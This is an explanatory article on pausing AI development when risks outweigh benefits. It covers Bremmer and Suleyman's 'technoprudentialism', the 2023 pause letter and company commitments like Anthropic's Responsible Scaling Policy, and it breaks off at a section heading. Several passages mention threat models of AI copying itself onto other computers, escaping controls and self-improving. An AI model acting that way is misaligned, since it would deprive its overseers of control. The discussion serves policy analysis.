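# Techno-prudentialism: pausing AI development when its risks outweigh its benefits

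## What techno-prudentialism means

Techno-prudentialism is the view that AI development should pause when its risks outweigh its benefits, and otherwise continue. It is one position in a debate that began in the United States in early 2023 over how fast companies should build more capable AI, and whether anyone should be able to make them stop. People who hold the view may welcome every AI system built so far and still want the next one delayed, because they are weighing future risks and benefits.

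Political scientist Ian Bremmer and AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman coined "technoprudentialism" in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023) for a plan to manage AI's risks to world stability much as financial regulators manage risks to the banking system. The word's use for pausing AI development when its risks outweigh its benefits came later. Their plan contains no rule for pausing, and few of the people who favour such a rule use the word.

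Techno-prudentialism has four parts. A comparison of risks and benefits gives the reason for pausing. A trigger (a measurement, an event or somebody's judgment) starts the pause. The pause must cover a specific kind of work. An exit condition sets out what developers must show before that work resumes.

Suppose a government tests each new model for the ability to copy itself onto other computers and keep running there. The rule might be that a developer whose model completes four fifths of the test tasks (the trigger) must stop training stronger models, and may resume after demonstrating that the model cannot escape its controls (the exit condition). Whoever wrote the rule weighed the risks against the benefits when choosing that test and that score, so nobody weighs them again when a result comes in.

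Almost everyone in the debate weighs AI's risks against its benefits, so the comparison alone does little to distinguish their positions. The campaign group PauseAI wants an immediate pause, but it accepts in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that stopping too early would forfeit some of AI's benefits, and that "we need to balance the risks with the costs of pausing." It thinks the chance of a catastrophe soon is already high enough to justify pausing now. At the other end of the debate, the R Street Institute, a US think tank, also weighs costs against risks in *Stop the AI Pause*, its response to the March 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories for a six-month halt. It takes AI's potential dangers seriously but concludes that a pause has significant costs and risks of its own, which policymakers should try to avoid.

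Unlike both, techno-prudentialists leave the question of pausing open until they see more evidence. They could agree with PauseAI after one bad test result, or go years without wanting to stop anything.

### What a pause would stop

Proposals to pause usually concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. Which models count as frontier changes as the technology improves. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote in 2023 that frontier models used five billion times the computing power of the leading models of a decade before. They added that only three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, open-source teams had matched its performance with models less than one-sixtieth the size. So a pause at the frontier would hold back new abilities while existing ones kept getting cheaper and spreading.

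"Development" also covers several activities, and a pause could stop some of them and leave others alone.

Proposals for a pause usually target training, because the largest training runs need enormous numbers of chips and are comparatively hard to hide. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reported that at a conference panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier training. Another panellist, the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak, associated a ban on training with "an exhaustive surveillance state", which raises the question of how closely governments would have to monitor even this comparatively visible activity.

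A halt on release keeps a model away from customers, but the company that built it may go on using it. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) argues that this internal use deserves attention first, because companies often run their most capable versions in-house before anyone outside gets access, and most product regulation applies only at release. The difference matters a great deal if the worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train more capable successors, because that could happen without any model being released.

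Research is the broadest activity a pause could cover. Pausing it would mean stopping work on better training methods, much of which needs only modest equipment and some of which needs only a whiteboard. Including research therefore makes a pause much harder to verify, but if research continues, better methods will accumulate and be ready to use when training resumes.

### The neighbouring positions

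Five positions recur in the debate, and people often use "pause" loosely for several of them:

- No pause: development continues, and governments deal with any harms by other means.
- Pacing: the growth of AI capabilities slows but does not stop.
- Conditional pause: a halt begins when a stated condition is met and ends when another is met.
- Moratorium: a halt begins at once, whatever current measurements of risk show, for a fixed or open-ended time.
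- Permanent ban: the law forbids some kind of AI for good. The usual candidate is superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks.

Techno-prudentialism is the view that AI development should be paused when its risks outweigh its benefits. Much of the news in 2026 was about pacing AI, which means slowing it down rather than pausing it. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if that proved necessary, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). By September, several heads of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown, as TechRadar reported in *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

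These positions overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's survey of the arguments, includes a proposal to pause only until a regulatory agency exists. The agency would then approve small AI systems with little scrutiny and check frontier models for dangerous abilities such as hacking or spreading copies of themselves. Such a pause could start at once, like a moratorium, and has an exit condition, like a conditional pause. But the condition is only that the agency exists, so the pause could end without the models having become any less dangerous.

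Any of the halts can also be a unilateral pause, in which one company or country stops while its rivals continue. Each also determines whether the burden of proof falls on those who want to continue or those who want to stop. A moratorium puts it on the developers from the first day. Under a conditional pause, work continues until someone shows that the trigger condition has been met, and then stays stopped until the developer shows that the exit condition has been met. Much therefore depends on how hard it is to prove that each condition has been met.

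It is hard to say how many people hold each view. *Polls on de/accelerating AI*, a post on the online forum of effective altruism, contains one informal count. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. The poll offered 21 options, from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to never building human-level AI, and drew 39 votes. About 26% wanted to pause AI now in some form, 21% wanted a pause if a particular event occurred or a threshold was reached, and 13% wanted human-level AI never to be built. Another 31% preferred some other regulation, 5% were neutral and 5% wanted to speed up AI at a safety-minded US company.

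About ten of the 39 voters chose a pause now, and eight chose a conditional pause. Even if they had been a random sample of the forum's readers, the true share for a conditional pause could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 36%. But they chose to vote, on a website whose readers think about AI risk far more than most people do, and the poll's author warned of a possibly large bias. The results are therefore no guide to public opinion, or even to opinion among effective altruists.

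The ballot is more useful than the result because it shows how widely conditional pauses can vary. It listed three, each with a different trigger: AI greatly accelerating progress on AI (by a factor of ten, say), a major disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and unemployment above about 20%. The author ranked all the options from most favourable to AI to most hostile and put these three tenth, fourteenth and seventeenth, with outright bans on AI agents and on large training runs in between. A person who accepts one trigger may therefore think another is far too timid or comes far too late.

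One commenter opposed both regulating and subsidising AI, but only as a temporary policy for systems about as risky as smartphones. For more capable AI agents, the commenter favoured legal liability, along with economic rights for the AIs themselves. Someone can therefore expect the risks of AI to grow without supporting a pause.

### What the word meant in 2023

Bremmer runs Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and in 2023 headed the startup Inflection AI. Their essay came out in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that August. They thought the debate was stuck on a false choice between using AI to expand national power and stifling it to avoid its risks, and they borrowed an alternative from finance.

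Microprudential regulators check whether each bank is sound, while macroprudential regulators look for risks to the whole financial system before they cause harm. Ten banks may each pass inspection while all holding the same bad mortgages, a danger that inspectors will miss if they look at each bank separately. Bremmer and Suleyman had in mind the international bodies that watch for such risks, including the Financial Stability Board and the International Monetary Fund, which try to prevent crises without jeopardising economic growth. Technoprudential governance would likewise try to prevent AI from threatening geopolitical stability without holding back innovation.

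The appeal of the financial analogy was partly political. *Can the world learn how to govern artificial intelligence*, from Bremmer's company GZERO Media, argues that the United States, China and Europe keep working together in the financial bodies despite their other disputes because none of them can risk a breakdown of global finance. The analogy also looks weakest here, because Bremmer and Suleyman themselves describe Washington and Beijing as treating AI as a contest that only one side can win. Governments that think so have less reason to submit to a neutral board than governments that all lose money in a banking crash.

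The essay sets out five principles for governing AI. Governance should be precautionary, because some of AI's possible harms are irreversible and nobody knows their scale. It should be agile, because fixed rules will fall behind the technology. It should be inclusive, which mainly means involving AI companies, because they control the systems and understand them better than governments do. It should be impermeable, covering every country and the whole supply chain from chips to users, because a single dangerous model that gets loose in one place can do damage worldwide. It should also be targeted, with different tools for different risks.

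On these principles the authors wanted to build at least three institutions, and Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) gave a reason for each:

- A scientific panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change would report regularly on the state of AI and its risks, because authorities cannot deal with a technology they do not accurately understand.
- An arms-control arrangement between the United States, China and their largest technology companies would monitor inputs such as advanced chips and data centres, in order to contain an all-out race.
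- A Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, would watch for weaknesses and respond to crises, because AI will almost certainly spread to people who want to use it as a weapon.

*Beyond the Paradox*, a reply from One World Trust, a group that works on global governance, welcomed the principles but found gaps in the proposed institutions. Others had already proposed a climate-style panel for AI. Bremmer and Suleyman called for governance with no gaps but offered no overarching convention to connect the separate regimes, as the UN's Law of the Sea convention does for the oceans. One World Trust also wanted more use of existing UN agencies. This last criticism has some merit. Bremmer and Suleyman discuss the EU's AI Act and the G7's talks on AI, find the efforts to date inadequate and recommend starting from scratch. They never mention the AI principles of the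 OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, or UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, although governments had adopted both by 2021.

### Why the 2023 plan is not a pause rule

The essay uses the word "pause" three times: in a section heading, "Too powerful to pause"; in an idiom, that the arrival of self-improving AI "should give everyone pause"; and in a description of how Washington and Beijing think, where a pause to assess risks would look like "foolish unilateral disarmament". Bremmer and Suleyman doubt that governments control AI as firmly as this attitude assumes, but they do not recommend pausing. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023), a one-page definition, called AI "too beneficial to reflexively ban".

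Two of their proposals come close to a stopping rule. The first would give the stability board authority to take down an extremely dangerous model that someone had uploaded, or to direct national authorities to do it. That power applies to models already in circulation, so the developer could still train the next one. The second would require developers to prove a system safe "above some reasonable threshold", alongside licensing and approval processes. A threshold combined with an approval process could become a conditional pause, but the authors did not say what should happen to development when a system falls short, or what would let it resume. One World Trust noticed this gap and argued that governments would need the ability to halt AI development in the coming years.

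The banking analogy can carry more of this than Bremmer and Suleyman asked of it. Mehta, who does not cite them, proposes controls on AI used inside companies that tighten when capabilities surge and relax in calmer periods, in the way that bank regulators ask for thicker capital cushions during a credit boom. One of the measures behind the controls, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

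ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy and R is its reach into other systems and users, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest value seen in the industry. A very capable model sealed inside a test environment would have an R near 0 and so score near 0 overall, which would make it look harmless, so Mehta sets a minimum R for the strongest models. Models with high scores get tighter isolation, slower deployment and more outside audits, and a bad result on a test announced in advance can tighten the controls immediately.

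That last provision is fully a trigger, but it leads to a graded series of restrictions, which is closer to pacing than to a halt. The formula also measures only possible damage, not benefits, so somebody would still have to decide how much damage to risk for a given benefit.

Mehta acknowledges that the analogy with finance fails in some places. Auditors cannot check an AI system's capability on a balance sheet, and no market constantly reprices the risk that an AI company poses. AI also changes in weeks or quarters, while credit cycles take years. When precautions fail in finance, a central bank can act as lender of last resort and flood the system with money, but nobody has a comparable remedy for an AI system that has spread while pursuing goals its makers did not intend. The lack of a remedy is probably the best reason for someone who likes the 2023 plan to want a pause rule as well,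 because prevention matters more when no rescue is possible.

The name did not catch on as its promoters hoped. GZERO Media, which spelled it "techno-prudentialism", predicted that it would "almost certainly come to define the way AI is governed". A few months later, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) restated their five principles in *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, without using the term.

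Both meanings rest on the belief that AI's benefits are too large to give up and some of its harms too large to repair, so action should come before the harm. Bremmer and Suleyman proposed institutions, specifying who should monitor AI, who should sit on the stability board, and which chips to count. A conditional pause is a decision rule that someone has to apply. That could be a national regulator, a company acting on its own promise, or a stability board if governments gave it the power to halt training.

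## The 2023 pause letter and the companies' promises to stop

The argument over pausing AI became public in March 2023. No US agency then had clear power to halt the training of a model, so campaigners asked the companies to stop voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training anything more powerful than that model for at least six months. No laboratory did, but within a year several were publishing rules about when they would stop. The history of those rules is the best evidence so far on whether a company can enforce a conditional pause on itself.

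### What the signers asked for

The Future of Life Institute is a US non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its staff wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The letter called for a halt that outsiders could verify, covering every key developer. It also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a halt quickly.

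The halt would cover only new models "more powerful than GPT-4". Companies could keep selling their existing systems, and the signers wanted research to turn towards making those systems safer and more reliable. The institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a rough measure of a model's power, so that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

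The letter also sets out a general principle that developers should build powerful AI only once there is well-justified confidence that "their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable", and that the bigger a system's possible effects, the greater that confidence must be. This puts the burden of proof on developers. It is also stricter than techno-prudentialism, because it would rule out a system with enormous expected benefits and a small risk nobody could control, even though such a system might be worth building on balance.

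The letter is less clear about how much confidence would have been enough. The signers wanted protocols that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and as precedent they cited the OECD principle that AI should not pose an unreasonable safety risk. But these are different standards. A drug can have a well-documented and reasonable risk of a serious side effect without being safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

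The six-month length did not fit the principle either. The Future of Life Institute conceded that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped that a pause would build the political will for them. The letter set a minimum length for the pause but no real condition for ending it, so if the protocols had still been unfinished in September 2023, the signers would have had to ask for a second pause.

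### What followed

Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented on the day the news broke. The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures. The institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the early signers, though it had to remove names that pranksters added after the text leaked. Some genuine signers expressed reservations. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

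No government imposed the moratorium. It might have changed little anyway, because many people in the debate thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare before training their next big models. When a forum for effective altruists held a debate on pausing that September, the organisers found no one to argue for a six-month pause. People had signed the letter to support a longer pause or a milder measure, or just to express alarm.

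Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for two decades, thought the signers had asked for far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) allowed that six months would be better than nothing but declined to sign because the letter understated the danger. He argued that engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody would survive a failed attempt at superintelligence to learn from it, so the first attempt would have to work. He saw no plan for ensuring that and thought research on controlling AI was falling further behind research on making it powerful.

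Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He thought countries should enforce it even at some risk of nuclear war. Anyone who thinks building superintelligence would probably kill everyone will readily accept that risk, and will see no use in a trigger for pausing, because in their view its condition has already been met. His disagreement with the letter's milder signers was therefore mostly about how likely extinction was. Somebody who put the chance at 1% could accept all of Yudkowsky's reasoning about first attempts and still be unwilling to risk a nuclear war.

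### The objections of 2023

Most opponents of the letter granted that AI could do harm. They thought a pause was the wrong remedy, for several separate reasons.

**Existing law can deal with harms as they appear.** A bank that uses AI to turn down black applicants already breaks fair-lending law, and medical-device regulators already oversee companies that sell diagnostic software. In April 2023 four US agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department's civil rights division, jointly stated that their existing powers covered automated systems. On this view, regulators who know each industry should act on actual harms, and there is no need to stop a technology because of hypothetical ones.

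This is a good answer for harms with a victim, a culprit and a court that can order compensation. The Future of Life Institute agreed that present harms such as discrimination deserved attention, but it also wanted new regulators and liability rules because it doubted the old ones would be enough. Yudkowsky's point about first attempts applies too, since nobody can sue after a catastrophe that kills everyone. Even for harms well short of extinction, sector regulators leave a gap, because they deal with products sold for some purpose, and a model still in training has no purpose or customers yet.

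In the week of the letter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, tried to use existing law by asking the Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of GPT models. The commission opened an investigation of OpenAI that summer, but OpenAI kept releasing models. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since decided that they needed new rules for frontier developers, which suggests that the old law had gaps.

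**Computing power would pile up during a pause.** If chips keep improving while training stands still, developers will have far more computing power on the day the pause ends, and AI could jump ahead suddenly instead of improving in steps that people can study. People in the debate call this build-up an overhang. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, put numbers on it in a passage that PauseAI reprints. The computing power a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, so after a pause of t years it would have grown by a factor of

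2^(t / 2.5)

which is 16 after ten years and 256 after twenty. The same formula gives only about 15% for the six months in the letter, so the objection has little force against the pause that the signers actually requested. It has much more against the long pauses that people like Yudkowsky preferred. The formula also leaves out improvements in training methods.

PauseAI calls an overhang a serious concern, but points to arguments that one is unlikely. It would also pause relevant improvements in chips and algorithms, though it admits that software is harder to trace than hardware. And it would not restart training until developers knew how to build safe AI, whatever hardware they had by then. A long halt on better chips would badly hurt companies such as Nvidia, and voters who support pausing chatbots might not support a measure that crashed the stock market. A cheaper remedy would be to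 lift the pause gradually, letting developers train somewhat larger models and study them before each further increase. That would at least keep developers from using the whole build-up in one training run.

If governments pause AI development too early and nothing bad happens, the public may conclude that campaigners raised a false alarm and ignore them when the danger is real. This objection applies less strongly to a conditional pause than to a moratorium.

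Campaigners replied that asking at the right moment is not enough to get a pause. PauseAI expects a treaty to take years of lobbying, during which investors will put more money into AI and gain more reason to fight restrictions. It adopts Stuart Russell's rule that when a deadline is unknown, people should act as if it were the earliest plausible one. Others thought a short pause in 2023 would have been nearly useless in itself but would have made later pauses easier, because governments would have learned how to carry one out.

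Events since then count somewhat against the objection. The letter failed and its six months passed without a catastrophe, yet by 2026 the heads of several AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown. So asking early for a pause did not exhaust the public's patience. But the objection is mainly about an actual pause that deprives people of jobs or medicines and then turns out to have been unnecessary, and no such pause has happened yet.

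Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, opposed a pause on two independent grounds: the world would probably never manage one that achieved its supporters' goals, and the global enforcement it needed would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Belrose also put the burden of proof on supporters of a pause, since governments do not pause most new technologies. Other opponents worried that a pause could hinder safety research. Much of what researchers know about controlling AI comes from experiments on capable models, so a complete halt might leave them guessing about systems they had never seen.

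PauseAI accepts much of this, and would let a regulator approve particular training runs so that researchers could learn from larger systems if they could assure the systems' safety. Its pause would cover models with more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and models that developers expected to exceed GPT-4. It would exclude most very narrow systems, such as those that classify medical images.

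PauseAI acknowledges specific dangers in pausing. It worries that pausing for too long could create a taboo on AI that permanently deprives people of its benefits and leaves them exposed to dangers that AI could have averted. It also concedes that a badly designed pause, such as one limited to a single country or poorly enforced, might be worse than none. But it would end the pause only once provably safe AI can be built. Nobody knows whether that will ever be possible, so the pause could easily last long after the benefits of resuming exceeded the risks.

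### If-then promises

While campaigners argued about stopping now, some researchers and companies worked on an agreement to stop later. A developer would announce that *if* its models gained a certain dangerous ability, *then* it would have certain safeguards in place, and would delay its work if they were not ready. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, helped to develop the idea. Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers, published the first such policy in September 2023 under the name Responsible Scaling Policy. It worked like this:

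1. Anthropic named dangerous abilities in advance, such as knowing enough biology to help somebody make a weapon. Having one of these abilities was a capability threshold.
2. It tested its models repeatedly as they grew.
3. A model that reached a threshold required a stricter set of safeguards, against misuse and against theft of the model. Anthropic called each set an AI Safety Level, or ASL.
4. If the safeguards were missing, Anthropic would pause training or delay release until they were in place.

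The fourth step made the policy a conditional pause. Anthropic would pause if a model had a dangerous ability without the matching safeguards, and resume once those safeguards were in place. It promised to stop "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz later quoted that sentence back at the company in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

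Testing had to identify a model as a risk before it became dangerous. Under its original method, Anthropic tested at least every time a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and it left a sixfold safety buffer below each threshold. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With the buffer, tests should raise the alarm at 100. A model that just passes at 99 units is tested again by 396, still well short of 600. If the buffer had been smaller than the testing interval, a model could have passed one test and become dangerous before the next.

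Anthropic's promise was least precise about the models most likely to cause a catastrophe. The company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it understood the stronger models better, as it explained when it revised the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

Other companies followed with similar wording. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 graded the risk from each model, after safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release only models graded medium or below, and would continue developing only those graded high or below. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 was more flexible. If a model reached a warning level before its safeguards were ready, the company would either pause further development or release, or take other steps, such as running more precise tests.

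That same month, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to set thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below them. Most leading developers had now accepted a conditional pause on paper, but each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could punish one that ignored them.

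### Karnofsky's case for waiting

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, worked with METR on the idea and in late 2023 made the fullest case for it over an immediate pause. He still estimated a 10% to 90% chance that AI with the wrong goals would end up running the world if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on the current path. He thought that if everyone shared his views, the world would immediately pause all work on larger models, better chips and better algorithms, then alternate small steps forward with further pauses, perhaps for decades.

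But not everyone shared them, and Karnofsky feared that campaigners who demanded a full pause would get only a partial one. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. A government might ban large training runs but leave chips and algorithms alone, so that progress came in a rush when the ban ended. Or the rules might depend on honesty, so that only the careful developers stopped. He did not think every partial pause was bad. A moratorium passed by the US Congress with broad public support would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first, because it would show other countries how seriously Americans took the threat. A pause by executive order, which the next president could cancel, would probably do harm.

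People could make if-then promises without agreeing about the risk. Somebody who thinks dangerous AI is fifty years away loses nothing by promising to stop when it arrives. Somebody who expects the safeguards to be ready in time can make the same promise, and so can somebody who expects it to require a stop next year. Karnofsky thought this coalition could establish that pausing is sometimes right, then argue about the conditions and write them into law. He thought voluntary policies were not enough and expected regulation to end up stricter. He also expected the first attempts to be poor, and preferred that companies make their mistakes in documents they could revise.

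An obvious weakness of the argument is that everyone might sign a promise that they don't expect to keep. Sceptics noticed at the time that Anthropic's early conditions were mostly security measures, so the company could carry them out and continue development. Karnofsky also disclosed a stake in the outcome. His wife is Anthropic's president, and through her he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. These points don't refute the argument, but they make the companies' behaviour the natural test of it. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy.

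### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Until then Anthropic had stated the promise in strong terms. The May version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". That month the company switched on its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that its newest model was too weak to help somebody make biological or chemical weapons. The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic didn't have to pause training or deployment.

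Anthropic's promise to stop always had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces how that clause widened. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was racing towards imminent catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. From 2024 it could loosen them if another developer had reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

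Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the general promise to pause. In its place are two lists: safeguards that Anthropic will adopt whatever anybody else does, and stronger ones that it recommends to the whole industry but will not adopt alone. Protection against theft by the most capable states moved to the second list. The company kept its existing safeguards, and a promise to delay in two situations:

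- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

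In the first situation, a rival's progress can end the pause even if Anthropic's model is exactly as dangerous as before. Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the case that worried people most in 2023. In such a race, Anthropic has promised to publish a risk report and explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, the comparison central to techno-prudentialism. The chief executive and another company officer make the final decision. If their case for continuing relies heavily on the risks that competitors are creating anyway, the board and a trust that oversees the company must also approve it.

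Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic also said that test results had turned out to be ambiguous. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear, partly because stronger models existed by the time it ended. The company added that governments had moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness, and that some of the safeguards were beyond any single company. In a report, RAND had called the highest level of security for models "currently not possible"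 and thought that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky also argued that Anthropic could describe risks more candidly under the new policy, because less would depend on whether a model had crossed a threshold. He thought that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop, possibly for years, because there was no other way to get security that could withstand state attackers in time. He did not think the staff had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt pressure to find that a model had not crossed a threshold.

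### What the critics said

Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep its promise, but still held that the company had broken it. Several Anthropic employees had defended the policy as binding. When a critic complained in 2023 that the conditions for a pause were unclear, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger answered that they were very clear and that the critic had evidently not read the document. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Some people had relied on such assurances when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it.

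Hubinger replied that he had only described where the lines were, and had never said that Anthropic could not move them. That is strictly true, since the company always reserved the right to revise the policy. But a promise to stop at a line means very little if the company can move the line when it gets there, and the employees who called the policy a commitment must have meant more than that.

Habryka thought that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it. He wanted the company to stop building stronger models and campaign for a general pause. But he thought that if it stopped because of the policy, it would look like a company that had sabotaged itself by accidentally promising to leave the race and now wanted to hold back everyone else.

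Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise, pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks, which they thought best. But they also thought a pause would have been a credible alarm because it would have been expensive, while a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model anyway will not get the same attention. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the extra openness, and noted that Anthropic would mostly be "grading its own homework".

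Anthropic softened its position slightly in April 2026, when it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the addition as mostly a clarification. A promise to consider pausing doesn't specify when the company must pause, so nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether it had kept the promise.

### When the party that must stop is also the judge

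The promises had some effect, because in some cases the threat of a halt gave people a deadline, and they met it. Anthropic says its policy led it to build filters that block dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Karnofsky, who by then had little reason to praise the old version, agreed that the company would not have defended its models so well without something like it. Eleven other companies eventually adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on them.

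The companies met the earlier requirement because the safeguards were practical to put in place. When the next level looked as if it might require years of waiting, Anthropic changed its policy before any model had triggered the requirement. So nobody has seen whether a company would stop if it reached its own threshold without the required safeguards. But a rule meant for emergencies has to hold even when following it could mean a long delay, and this one did not.

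Anthropic also made smaller changes in the same direction. In May 2025, the month the ASL-3 safeguards took effect, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It has also moved the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research several times. A model once met the threshold if it could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The February 2026 version instead required a model that could compress two years of earlier AI progress into one. In July, Anthropic specified that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress stayed steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. Anthropic published a reason for each change, and the reasons may well be good, but outsiders have no way to tell whether the company is learning how to measure danger or moving the threshold to avoid crossing it.

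Even a sincere company would have an awkward set of incentives. If five equal developers each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and one of them stops, the danger falls from about five points to four, and the other four take its customers. If they also speed up, the danger may not fall at all. The developer that stops suffers nearly all the losses and gets a small part of the benefit. This is a simplified version of Anthropic's argument about competition. The argument against a unilateral pause is sound, but it was just as sound when the company made its promise in September 2023.

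Companies can still stop when they choose to. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and safety (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was proactive and not a response to any incident. The company alone will decide in January whether to extend it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a kind of conditional pause, which would begin only if the people who would lose most from it changed their minds about whether AI can be built safely.

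If an outside enforcer had authority over every developer, companies could no longer use their rivals as an excuse not to stop. The enforcer would lose no revenue by declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. It would also be harder to persuade to relax a rule than a board of directors, which at Anthropic can currently approve changes to the company's policy after consulting its trust. But the enforcer would still have to interpret the same ambiguous test results and decide whether a model that knows a great deal of biology is dangerous enough to justify stopping an industry.

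## Working out when a pause is worth its cost

Whoever has the power to stop AI development, whether a board of directors or a national regulator, still has to decide when stopping is worthwhile. The rule "pause when the risks outweigh the benefits" confuses the question of whether advanced AI is worth having at all with the question of whether waiting is better than going ahead now. The decision to pause depends only on the second question.

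### Two questions in one slogan

Some invented numbers show the difference. Let success with advanced AI be worth +100, a catastrophe −100, and never building it 0. If p is the chance of catastrophe, going ahead is worth

100(1 − p) − 100p

which is positive whenever p is below 50%.

In case (a), p is 10%. Going ahead immediately is worth 80, so the benefits easily exceed the risks, and the slogan gives no reason to pause. But suppose a two-year pause would let researchers cut p to 6%, and we would lose 1 a year in delayed benefits. Pausing and then going ahead would be worth 94 − 6 − 2 = 86, so pausing is better even though the benefits of AI already far exceeded its risks without a pause.

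In case (b), p is 60%. Going ahead is worth −20, so the risks exceed the benefits and, under the slogan, development should pause. But suppose that a unilateral pause gives the lead to a less careful rival, whose chance of catastrophe is 70%. Pausing alone is then worth −40, which is worse than going ahead.

A pause can therefore be worthwhile even when the risks don't exceed the benefits, as in case (a), and may not be worthwhile even when they do, as in case (b). A techno-prudentialist can fix the slogan by applying it to the next step rather than to AI as a whole, and pausing when going ahead now is worth less than waiting. In these units, lowering p by one percentage point is worth 2, so the two-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers p by more than one point.

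A pause can turn from case (a) into case (b) if it lasts too long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements to restrain AI and finds that if a leader pauses alone, a follower who started six months behind overtakes it after about 12 months. That figure is mostly an assumption, because the model's settings already specify that the follower needs about a year to catch up. But if it is roughly right, a careful leader could take a short pause without losing its lead, but not a long one.

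### Jones on growth and extinction

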